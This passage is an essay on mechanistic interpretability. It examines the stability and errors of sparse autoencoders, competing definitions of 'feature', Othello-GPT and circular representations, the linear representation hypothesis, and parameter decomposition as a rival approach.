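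Agreement depends partly on the type of autoencoder. Those with the older penalty on total activity agreed more than those that keep a fixed number of latents active, and earlier studies of small dictionaries had found over 90 percent agreement. Longer training also increased agreement, but larger dictionaries agreed less. If larger dictionaries come closer to one ideal set, they should eventually agree more. The conjecture could still hold if even 131,000 latents are far too few and each dictionary samples a different part of the set, but it would then predict nothing about dictionaries of the sizes tested.

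Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues offered a more informative defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (June 2026). They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and checked how often each latent in one dictionary reappeared in the other 95. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of them, but most latents reappeared in nearly all or almost none. The average isn't directly comparable with the figures of Paulo and Belrose, who used different models and a stricter definition of a match.

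The unstable latents tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. Removing them damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their being active less often.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggested that different training runs produce different directions within the same region of activation space. As this predicts, the regions matched across runs even when the individual directions didn't. A classifier trained to recognize unstable directions in one dictionary worked about as well on another. They also built a dictionary from the latents that reappeared most often, and after brief further training it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one.

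This explanation improves on saying that autoencoders are unreliable, because it predicted a pattern that could have been absent. But it also implies that, within the shared regions, dictionaries give no reason to treat any particular set of directions as the network's features. One possible reason is that some features need more than one dimension, which would be a problem for the claim that features are directions.

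### What no dictionary explains

Even very large dictionaries leave part of each activation vector unexplained. Leo Gao and others at OpenAI found in 2024 that the error falls predictably as dictionaries grow, but seems to level off above zero. They suggested that some of what remains might be dense, like random noise, rather than a sum of a few features.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined the part of the activations in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 that sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct. A linear function of the activation vector predicted 70 to 95 percent of the variation in the size of this error and 15 to 72 percent of the variation in the error itself, more than would be expected if the errors were small, unrelated mistakes. Larger dictionaries mostly did poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

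The predictable part of the reconstruction error shrank as dictionaries grew, so it probably includes features the smaller dictionaries hadn't learned. In the middle layers, the rest of the error stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active latents was fixed. Autoencoders trained on this remaining error reconstructed it poorly, and the latents they found were less interpretable.

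The error might come from a weak encoder, since the encoder has to work out in one step which latents should be active. Engels and colleagues tested this by keeping the dictionary and replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of latents. This reduced the persistent part of the error only slightly. Predicting that part from the dictionaries of earlier layers reduced it more. A weak encoder therefore doesn't explain much of the error, though the directions in the dictionary could still be wrong.

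### Harmful intent

After results like these, several researchers stopped looking for the network's true features and recommended dictionaries as useful descriptions. Paulo and Belrose proposed treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition". Researchers can also test a dictionary's usefulness.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful user requests to a chat version of Gemma 2. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with new jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's safety training). Some prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous text.

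They compared a linear probe on the model's activations with classifiers that could use only one or a few latents. They expected the probe to do well on familiar prompts and the latent-based classifiers to do better on new ones. A probe can fit any accidental pattern in the training data, whereas a few well-chosen latents should capture only the concepts that matter.

The probe instead did better on the new prompts, with an almost perfect score above 0.999 (the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one). Classifiers using a single latent couldn't fit the training data. Those using around 20 latents fitted it and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new ones. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower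 than the original probe on the new prompts, so the reconstructions had lost some of the relevant information.

Smith and colleagues did not claim to know why the dictionary failed. It might lack the right latents or have learned them badly. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would fail. Latents for accidental patterns might also be as easy to pick as latents for harmful intent itself. They guessed that several of these explanations were true.

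The DeepMind team would not have changed its plans because of one experiment, but other groups had also found that dictionaries did worse than simpler methods. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for conditions that would favor classifiers based on latents. The related post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that these classifiers did not consistently beat the alternatives. The DeepMind team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They still thought dictionaries had uses, but they no longer expected them to transform interpretability and suspected that the field had invested too much in them. In December 2025 the team's leader went further in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), which described a move away from fully reverse-engineering models and towards methods that prove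 useful on concrete tasks.

### Where dictionaries have helped

Dictionaries did help the DeepMind team check its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this clue before the main comparison, which made the comparison a little unfair to dictionaries, since the probe might otherwise have relied on it. However, Kantamneni and colleagues could use simpler methods to find similar flaws in datasets.

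Dictionaries suit this kind of exploration because nobody has to decide in advance what to look for. Smith and colleagues saw promise in using them to audit models and investigate puzzling behavior. That hope is reasonable, but an auditor can find a good lead even if the latents don't match the network's features, and can then check it in other ways.

Circuit tracing requires more of a dictionary because it uses latents to reconstruct the steps of a calculation. An ordinary dictionary describes one layer at a time and can't show how one layer's features produce the next layer's. A *transcoder* learns to predict the output of a block of neurons from the block's input. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, each latent reads from one layer and contributes to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. Barez and colleagues explain in their 2026 survey that researchers can replace all of a model's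 neurons with a cross-layer transcoder and trace how its latents influence one another on a given prompt.

The substitute can match the original model exactly on a single prompt by copying the model's attention patterns and adding a correction for every error, so the match is no evidence that the latents are right. Without these aids, the substitute for a model with just 18 layers chose the same most likely next token as the original on only about half of a sample of ordinary text. Half is far above chance with tens of thousands of possible tokens, so the latents capture a good deal of the calculation. The diagrams are probably most useful as hypotheses about what a model is doing, to be tested by intervening on the model itself.

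Smith and colleagues made a more modest repair, aimed at latents that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens and often make no sense. A common penalty counts active latents, so it is the same for two latents each active on 5 percent of tokens as for one active on 10 percent and one never active. Summing the squares of these frequencies penalizes the uneven pair more (0.01 against 0.005). A penalty of this kind removed most of the overactive latents with little loss in reconstruction quality, and average interpretability stayed the same or improved slightly.

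### The tool, superposition or directions

Blaming the autoencoder is reasonable if someone can test that explanation, just as blaming a magnetic field for the stray planet in Lakatos's story is reasonable if someone can check for the field. Researchers ran such a test for absorption. They gave the autoencoder features that they had chosen themselves, with no superposition, and it failed in the same way as on a real model, so the autoencoder is clearly at fault. The case is nearly as good for latents that combine several features, since the penalty that rewards absorption also rewards them, although nobody can yet say which latents in a real dictionary are combinations.

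The DeepMind result also counts against dictionaries more than against the idea that directions carry meaning, because the probe that separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly is itself a direction. The probe's success doesn't show that the network uses that direction, or that harmful intent is one of its basic features.

The unexplained variance is harder to attribute to flaws in the dictionaries. A better encoder barely reduced the persistent part of the error, so part of each activation vector may not be a sparse sum of directions. Superposition could still describe the rest, but it would no longer be a complete account of a network's activations.

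Those who blame the autoencoders rarely mention that doing so also weakens the evidence for superposition. If autoencoders split features, merge them and choose different axes on each run, the number of latents is a poor guide to the number of features, and large dictionaries provide much less support for the hypothesis. The tests by Korznikov and colleagues weaken that support further. With realistic feature frequencies, every type of autoencoder recovered the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. Rare features should be the easiest for networks to store in superposition, so autoencoders perform worst on the features that matter most as evidence for it.

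Whether this amounts to shielding depends on the repair. Nested dictionaries and shared regions were progressive in Lakatos's sense, because both led to predictions that researchers then confirmed. But those predictions were about how autoencoders behave, and none of the repairs led to a new, confirmed prediction about superposition in language models. The "true features" conjecture comes closest to what critics mean by shielding. Latents merged as well as split, small dictionaries left things out, and agreement between runs fell as dictionaries grew, yet a supporter can still answer that a large enough dictionary would fix these problems.

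Smith and colleagues wrote that it is extremely hard to tell fundamental problems from fixable ones. Agreeing on a test in advance could help. A dictionary design would first have to recover known features from artificial data with realistic frequencies, correlations and hierarchies. If the same design then learned different latents from a real layer every time it was retrained or its size was changed, it would no longer be convincing to blame the design for the inconsistency. The designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested in early 2026 did not pass the first stage, since even the best missed more than half of the features.

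## Whether the claim about features can be refuted

When dictionaries gave odd results, researchers mostly blamed the dictionaries. Few questioned the claim that activations are built from features, each encoded as a direction. Lakatos would allow researchers to protect the central claims of their program, its "hard core", in this way. But the claim may also survive because the term "feature" is loose enough to fit any result.

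### Three definitions of "feature"

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions in 2022 and found fault with all of them:

- *Any function of the input.* This is close to the glossary of 2020. They thought it too broad, because "cat" and "car" seem to be features while "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of two.
- *A property that people can understand.* They thought this too narrow. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might detect a chemical structure for which nobody yet has a concept.
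- *A property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron.* They had this one in mind as they wrote, though they admitted that it is slightly circular.

Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, raised cases that are hard to classify. Is "dog" a single feature, or a combination of breeds such as greyhound? If a network counts how many times it has repeated a step, as a loop in a computer program does, is the count a feature? If a network is shown shapes in three colors and three outlines, does it have six features or nine?

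| Case | Any function of the input | Understandable property | Gets a neuron in a large enough network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and greyhound | Both are features, and so is "dog but not greyhound" | Both are features | Both are, if large networks have a neuron for each |
| Loop counter | A feature, because the input determines its value | Not to someone who sees only inputs and outputs | Unclear, because it is hardly a property of the input |
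| Red square | A feature, like red and square | A feature, like red and square | Nobody can tell without training larger networks |

The definitions also affect what the direction claim can rule out. Under the first, it rules out nothing, because every neuron counts as a feature, even 4e:55, and an activation vector is always a sum of neuron outputs along the neurons' own directions. The direction claim and the neuron claim are therefore both true of every network, even one with random weights. No layer needs more features than neurons to account for its activations, so there is nothing for superposition to explain.

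Under the second definition, the claim would be false if activations consisted largely of directions that the network needs but nobody can interpret. That could turn out to be true, and the part of each activation vector that dictionaries persistently fail to explain might be an example. But a defender can always say that nobody has interpreted those directions yet.

Under the third definition, the claim that a property is a feature can be confirmed but not refuted. Curve detectors qualify as features because they appear in many vision models above a certain size. But if no existing network has a neuron for a property, those networks may simply be too small. Elhage and colleagues also expected that even arbitrarily large models would keep many of their features in superposition. They conceded that the definition doesn't help with features that researchers have seen only in superposition,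 which are the ones the hypothesis is about. The definition also brings back a version of the neuron claim, now about ideal networks that nobody has built. It could be refuted if it specified how large a network must be, but they didn't give a size.

### Lakatos on changing definitions

Elhage and colleagues thought it important not to settle on a definition too early, and in a note they cited Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* in support. The book is earlier than his essay on research programmes. In it, an imaginary class discusses the conjecture that for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Then a student proposes a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle, for which the sum is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

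One response is to declare that the hollow cube was never a proper solid. Lakatos called this monster-barring and thought little of it as a general method. A better response is to find the step in the proof that fails for the hollow cube and add what that step requires to the conjecture. Both responses change the definition, but only the second helps explain why the conjecture holds where it does. The book therefore supports leaving "feature" undefined for a while, provided that any change of definition does more than remove a counterexample.

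### Exotic features

Elhage and colleagues wrote that whether a representation is linear "depends on what you consider to be the features." They gave an example of a code that doesn't look linear at all, which squeezes two numbers x and y, each between 0 and 1, into a single number t:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z

The brackets mean rounding down, and Z is a whole number. If Z is 10, x is 0.37 and y is 0.52, then Zx is 3.7, which rounds down to 3, and t is 0.352. The first decimal digit of t gives a rough value for x, and the remaining digits give y. A later layer can't recover y from t with a weighted sum, because y climbs from 0 to 1 and drops back to 0 ten times as t increases.

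They added that such codes can still count as "linear representations with more exotic features". One way is to call t itself the feature. The layer then has one feature along one direction, and the representation is linear. But any activation can be relabeled this way, so the claim that features are directions no longer rules anything out. An exotic feature that someone reads off the activations is also easy to vary, in Deutsch's sense.

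Elhage and colleagues instead predicted that networks would rarely use such codes, because most of a network's calculation is linear and the network would have to decode t before it could do much with x or y. The steep jumps that rounding requires would also be hard to learn in training. They estimated that a simple version of the code would need about 36 neurons before it did better than linear compression. Experiments could refute the prediction that such codes are rare, as long as researchers decide what x and y are before they examine the network.

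Replacing the proposed features with new ones has some value if people can define the new features without looking at the activations, because a search could then fail to find them. It has more value if it leads to further discoveries. The claim that features are directions has one good example of such a change.

### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, and had to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time.

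Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the model's activations. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 percent of the time, which was not much better than probes of an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong 1.7 percent of the time. When the researchers altered the activations until the output of such a probe matched a different board, the model mostly predicted moves that were legal on that board. So the model used a representation of the board, but the representation apparently had no simple linear form.

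This counted against the direction claim. Olah argued that the model might still be linear in some other set of features, and that the more complex probes might be picking those up. Neel Nanda independently had the same idea and found the features. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to report whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"):

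| Method | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|
| Guess the most common state of the square at that point in the game | 61.8% |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

The first linear probe failed because it could not compute a disc's colour from whose turn it was and whether the disc was "mine" or "yours". Let p be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, and let q be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A disc is black when p and q are equal and white when they differ. A linear probe needs weights a and b and a constant c that make ap + bq + c positive for black discs and negative for white ones. For the two cases with black discs, a + b + c and −a − b + c must both be positive. Their sum is 2c, so c must be positive. For the two cases with white discs, a − b + c and −a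 + b + c must both be negative. Their sum is also 2c, so c must be negative, and no such weights exist. The nonlinear probe succeeded because it could compute the colour from p and q itself.

The new description also made the model easier to control. Li and colleagues had needed repeated small adjustments to change a disc's color in the model's activations, but Nanda and colleagues could do it by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction. With no intervention, the model's predictions averaged 2.72 errors against the legal moves on the altered board. The older method reduced this to 0.12, and addition reduced it to 0.10. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves and, unexpectedly, a direction for discs that the latest move has flipped.

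In a comment added to the toy models paper of Elhage and colleagues, Nanda wrote that the hypothesis "faced genuine risk of falsification" in this case. That is true of Nanda's own proposal, because a probe for "mine" and "yours" could have done as badly as the first probe. Olah's prediction was safer. He predicted only that *some* set of features would be linear, so if this set had failed, he could have suggested another. Still, the defense went against the evidence of the time and led to specific discoveries, which probably makes it the clearest progressive step in the history of the direction claim.

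The board representation doesn't explain everything Othello-GPT does, because from about the middle of the game the model often works out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. A linear probe can also find directions that a model ignores. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers (2023)* reports that a one-layer version of Othello-GPT has a linear representation of the board that plays no causal role in its choice of moves. Othello-GPT is also not evidence for superposition, because three directions for each of the 64 squares, plus one per square for flipped discs, make 256, and the model has 512 dimensions.

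Nanda and colleagues were cautious about what counts as a natural feature. Suppose a model of the physical world has a neuron whose output is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it represents squared distance linearly, and squared distance is the quantity in Newton's law of gravitation. They concluded that the choice may be "in the eye of the beholder". Researchers can get some evidence for one description over the other by checking how later layers use the output. If those layers take its square root before using it, distance is the better description.

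### Days of the week

Some features may not fit on a line under any sensible description. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, in order, and do the same with the months. If the days are numbered from 0 to 6, day d lies at about

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

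in some plane of the activation space. Moving two days ahead means turning through two sevenths of the circle.

Any circle has two coordinates, so Engels and colleagues needed a way to tell a two-dimensional feature from a pair of one-dimensional ones. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation, it splits into parts that are statistically independent, like latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, like dog breeds that each have their own direction. The days of the week don't split in either way. Once you know one coordinate of a day, only one or two values are possible for the other.

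They then tested whether models use the circle, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B completed 31 of 49 such prompts correctly, and 125 of 144 about months. The researchers moved the model's activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average value. In early layers, this changed the answer nearly as much as copying in the whole layer's activation from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles but can hardly do the task, so a model can have such a structure without being able to use it for the task.

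There are at least three ways to describe the circle:

| Description | Features in the plane | What it leads us to expect |
|---|---|---|
| One feature for each day | Seven | Nothing about the order of the days, or about points between them |
| One feature for each coordinate | Two | The model can use either coordinate by itself |
| One circular feature | One | Neighboring days are next to each other, and points between them mean times between them |

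The first description treats the circle as an ordinary case of superposition, much like the pentagon in the toy model. The second shows that the circle doesn't strictly refute the idea that activations are sums of one-dimensional features, since any point in a plane is a sum of two coordinates. But the features are then the two coordinates, and it is hard to say what either one means.

The evidence favors the third. Olah suggested in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that if a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, this would be evidence that the feature is continuous. Engels and colleagues report a similar test on Mistral 7B, where "very early" on a given day lay towards the day before and "very late" towards the day after.

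The choice matters for superposition, because seven features in two dimensions count as superposition and one two-dimensional feature does not. It also affects the evidence from dictionaries, which can represent one curved feature with many latents. Engels and colleagues argue that a sparse autoencoder will do this with a circle, because using two latents at once increases the sparsity penalty.

### Extended or given up?

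In his 2024 note for Anthropic, Olah conceded that the toy models paper had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. The paper had promised an appendix on multidimensional features, which never appeared. Olah dropped the first claim and kept the second. Under the second claim, when several features are present, their vectors add up, and when a feature gets stronger, its vector gets longer without changing direction.

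The new version retreats on one-dimensional features, but it still rules some things out. If a longer vector means more of the same thing, a change of meaning has to be a change of angle. The circle of days in GPT-2 fits this rule, since its radius seems to reflect intensity. A neuron that outputs 1 for cats and 3 for cars would break it. Some recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one step at a time, also break it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Csordás and others in which such networks store the positions of tokens in concentric layers, like an onion. Olah said that if features don't add and scale, it is "back to the drawing board", and researchers would have to rethink even how to interpret weights.

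Curved representations have since turned up in more practical settings. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text of fixed width. The model represents the number of characters in the line as a position on a curve, which families of sparse latents cover piece by piece. Attention heads then twist the curve to estimate how much room is left. The researchers confirmed parts of this account by intervening on the model, and they found character sequences that disrupt its count. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies suggesting that refusal and truthfulness are multidimensional too.

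*The Shape of Beliefs (2026)* reports a result that is harder to reconcile with the new version of the claim. It studies how language models represent the mean and spread of a distribution. The researchers mapped how activations change when only the mean varies and when only the spread varies, then combined the two maps to predict the activations for other pairs of values. The predictions didn't match the actual activations, possibly because the two quantities interact. If mean and spread are separate features, their effects on the activations don't seem to add.

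A defender could reply that mean and spread form a single two-dimensional feature, which may well be true. But the same reply is available whenever two features fail to add. If researchers keep merging features this way, they end up with one feature that fills the whole layer, and the claim becomes as empty as it was under the broadest definition. Engels and colleagues require features to be "low-dimensional" but don't limit the number of dimensions, and the additive version of the claim needs such a limit.

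### The weak claim and the strong claim

Smith distinguishes two forms of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions. The weak form is that some or many features are directions, and Smith considers it well supported. The strong form is that all or nearly all features are.

Lee and colleagues point out that the strong form is much easier to refute, because a single clear counterexample is enough. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models (2026)* calls it "almost certainly false" for transformers, though in a demanding version that also requires the directions to be universal and not entangled with one another. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, because if one feature isn't a direction, others may be, and if a hypothesis fails in one model, researchers can soon test it in a new one. Lee and colleagues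 found that researchers most often use the hypothesis to justify their tools, and that in practice they usually mean the weak form. But the weak form can't justify much, since finding that gender is a direction in one model's last layer is little evidence about deception in the middle of another.

Their remedy is to state the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the data with each claim. The resulting claims are modest, but some are informative. They cite work by Merullo and others on two language models, which found linear representations of relations whose terms often appear together in the training text, such as a country and its capital. It found none for rarer pairings, such as a company and its chief executive. Tests on another model could refute the claim that relations become linear once they are common enough.

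### What a list of features would leave out

Smith argues that much work on dictionaries also depends on the assumption that each direction has a single meaning people can understand without knowing the rest of the network. Either assumption could be true without the other. For example, a network could store everything as directions, but many of those directions, like the loop counter, could make sense only to someone who knows the program. If both assumptions are true, a long enough list of features completely describes the network, and researchers could check a model for safety by going through the list.

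Smith doubts both, and argues against the strong claim using an essay by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett attacked the idea that a system can use knowledge only if it represents that knowledge explicitly. Suppose a chess player decides how to move a knight by looking up a rule in the mind. Something still has to apply the rule, and if applying each rule requires looking up another, the explanation never ends. At some point the system must behave correctly without looking up a rule, and Dennett calls this kind of knowledge tacit.

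Smith's clearest example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. It may prefer one move to another because that move scored slightly better in a long search through possible continuations. The reason for the preference may then not be stored anywhere in the system. If a language model pursued a goal in a similar way, researchers looking for a "goal" feature would not find one.

A defender of the direction claim can accept nearly all of this. The account Olah and colleagues gave in 2020 includes the weights in circuits as well as features, and knowledge of how knights move could be spread over those weights. The direction claim covers only what is represented in the network's activations. AlphaZero's search also relies on its network's judgements about positions, and Smith agrees that some of these can be read from the network. On this view, tacit knowledge is a serious problem for anyone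 who hopes to use a list of a model's features to prove that the model is safe, but it doesn't contradict the direction claim.

I think this reply succeeds, but it narrows "Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks" to a claim about the format in which networks store their intermediate results. Smith has praised what this narrower idea achieved, calling it "quite great science" in a reply to a comment that the toy models gave reasons to expect sparse autoencoders to work, and that the autoencoders then did.

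The commenter had noted that existing methods can't tell whether the strong claim is false or is true of features that nobody can understand. Smith agreed that tests to tell these apart are hard to design, and thought researchers should prioritize finding a version of the claim with strong predictions. The additive version could be one. Researchers would set the largest number of dimensions a feature may have, choose pairs of unrelated properties in advance, and measure how a model's activations change with each property alone and with both together. If the two separate changes regularly failed to add up to the combined change, and merging the properties into one feature exceeded the limit on dimensions, the claim would be false for that model.

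## The rival proposal that mechanisms are the units

Elhage and colleagues assumed that the basic units of networks are features and tried to define them. Lee Sharkey, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejects that assumption and proposes in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that "mechanisms are the fundamental unit of neural networks". A mechanism is roughly a step in the network's calculation, and Sharkey looks for mechanisms in the weights instead of the activations. If Lakatos was right that only a better rival overthrows a theory, the claim about features will stand until a proposal like Sharkey's does better.

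### Two waves and a crisis

In Kuhn's account of science, researchers solve puzzles within a shared framework until unsolved anomalies pile up. A crisis follows, in which they question basic assumptions, and most eventually move to a new framework. Sharkey thinks the same cycle happens on a smaller scale inside mechanistic interpretability, and calls the smaller frameworks waves.

The first wave ran from about 2012 to 2021. Many people doubted that deep networks contained any structure worth finding, so simply showing that a neuron detected something was a contribution. Polysemantic neurons ended this wave. The field had overlooked neuroscientists' work on mixed selectivity, but Sharkey doubts that knowing more neuroscience would have saved it much time.

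The second wave began in 2022 with the toy models of superposition, and sparse dictionaries became its main method. Its anomalies are that "feature" has no good definition, that latents split into several or absorb one another, and that no one has explained why related features tend to have related directions. Sharkey dates the crisis to 2025 and thinks the DeepMind team's disappointing results with dictionaries finally triggered it.

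He calls this history "vague and handwavy" and accepts that it is partly subjective. He acknowledges that good second-wave work was still appearing when he wrote, and that someone who sees the field as a branch of machine learning could reasonably conclude that it has no paradigm yet. He also works on the proposed successor, which gives him a stake in there being a crisis.

### Taking the weights apart

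*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) summarizes the case for studying weights. If training writes a network's mechanisms into its weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. A network shouldn't need all its mechanisms at once. If some combination of weights stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing it shouldn't change the network's output on a sentence about tax law.

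Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, turned this idea into a method called parameter decomposition. They treat all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and split it into several lists of the same length, called components. The components should have three properties:

- **Faithful:** they add up to the original weights.
- **Minimal:** the network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
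- **Simple:** each involves as little of the network's machinery as possible.

The pentagon network, which stores five features in two dimensions, has a weight matrix W with five columns, one for each feature's direction. W is the sum of five matrices, each of which keeps one column of W and has zeros everywhere else. If only feature 1 is active, at a value of 1, the first matrix alone gives the same output as the whole network. Each matrix is as simple as possible because it has rank one, meaning that it responds to one direction in its input and produces output along one direction. Standard ways of factoring a matrix would find at most two pieces, because W has only two rows.

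To find such components without knowing them in advance, Braun and colleagues train them in four steps:

1. Penalize any difference between the sum of the components and the original weights.
2. Estimate how much each component affects the output on the current inputs.
3. Run the network with only the most influential components, and penalize any difference from the original output.
4. Penalize the components in use for having a high rank or spanning many layers.

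Braun and colleagues tested this on toy models with 5 features in 2 dimensions and 40 features in 10. The components pointed almost exactly along the true feature directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.998 and 0.996, but were 7 to 11 percent too short. They suspected that interference caused the shortening. In the pentagon, for example, features 1 and 3 produce a false signal for feature 2 when they are active, and reproducing that signal also requires feature 2's column.

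This first method needed a lot of compute because every component was as large as the whole network. Researchers also had to guess how many components an input needs. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the components with rank-one pieces of single matrices, called subcomponents. A small extra network predicts how necessary each subcomponent is for a given input, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the prediction is g, training multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1. A subcomponent rated 1 therefore stays intact, while one rated 0 can be multiplied by anything from 0 to 1, and the output should stay the same. On the same two toy models, this method found the directions almost perfectly and got their lengths right to within about 1 percent.

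### Features as whatever sets off a mechanism

Braun and colleagues suggest defining features as "properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms". "Cat or car" is then a feature only if the network has a mechanism dedicated to that combination. Neuron 4e:55 alone would not show that such a mechanism exists, because a researcher would have to find out what the weights around it do. The definition doesn't require people to understand the property, and it doesn't refer to a larger network that nobody has built. It also suggests that the latent for Einstein points partly in the direction of physics because the network applies its physics mechanisms to activations that lie in that direction.

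This definition is only as clear as the definition of a mechanism. Sharkey says mechanisms have a formal definition, but the three properties can conflict, and researchers have to decide how much weight to give each.

The choice affected the results for a toy network that computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. The first method split the weights leading out of the neurons into about 100 components, roughly one per function. The second put them all in one large component. Bushnaq and colleagues think the second result is correct and attribute the first to a badly chosen setting. But their own method also splits these weights into roughly one piece per function if the pressure to use few subcomponents is too strong. The error in the output then rises, which gives researchers some warning. This is an advantage over a dictionary, which can reconstruct the activations better by splitting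 a feature.

### A small language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out only the matrices that convert tokens to and from activation vectors. They weakened the supposedly unnecessary subcomponents at random, but also searched for the combinations of weakenings that would do the most damage and trained the decomposition to withstand them.

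They also added a penalty on subcomponents that the model uses often. In some earlier runs, a subcomponent of the weights had seemed to be polysemantic too, doing one job when its input was strongly positive and an unrelated job when it was strongly negative.

The finished decomposition uses about 10,000 subcomponents, and the model needs 205 of them on an average token. Many respond to something recognizable, such as the word "it" or forms of the verb "to be". In one attention layer, a pair of subcomponents makes the model attend to recent tokens through several attention heads at once. Removing one of the pair greatly reduced that attention. This is probably the method's best result so far, because dictionaries have worked poorly on calculations spread over several heads.

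The researchers also edited one subcomponent by hand to make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had the same effect with fewer side effects, and the researchers admit that they picked an easy case.

To check how much of the model the decomposition captures, they measured its loss with different sets of subcomponents. They also worked out how far into its original training the model had reached the same loss:

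| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unnecessary ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those rated above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The subcomponents together reproduce the model well, but those rated as necessary leave out much of what it learned in the last seven eighths of its training. The ratings also fail under a search for harmful combinations. The output differed from the original by 0.83 on a standard measure (KL divergence) after 20 steps of the search, and by 40 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches would be undesirable, because a search can add up many small interference effects that hardly ever matter in practice, but they don't know how much resistance is enough.

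### Larger models

In May 2026, the researchers announced that parameter decomposition was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", in a post that the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) reposted. In September, *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied it to single matrices from three larger models. A language model saw four passages on which a component was active and one from a different component, and had to pick the odd one out, a task on which guessing would score 0.20.

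| Model | 2026 method of Bushnaq and colleagues | Method of Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.57 |

Cao and colleagues were testing a competitor's method, and they applied it to one matrix at a time instead of a whole model. But even when they gave it a training signal from the matrix's own output, as their own method has, its scores on the two larger models stayed close to chance. For now, the announcement looks too optimistic.

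Their own method works on larger models by using features again. It learns a dictionary of activation features together with the weight components, and each feature switches on the component paired with it. They have used it on all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small and on one matrix of Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. They left out the requirement that removing unnecessary components preserve the output, because it had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces computation in another way, by looking only for the mechanisms that a model uses on a chosen set of inputs.

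### Shai's rewriting

Adam Shai, commenting on Sharkey's post, thought parameter decomposition sounded much like the second wave with activations replaced by parameters. To show the similarity, Shai rewrote Sharkey's argument for an imaginary paradigm called "Activation Decomposition", in which mechanisms are circuits built from the parts of activations and features are the input properties that activate those circuits. The rest of the argument hardly changes. Shai added that people who call features fundamental usually mean representations that the network actually uses, which is why they test features by intervening.

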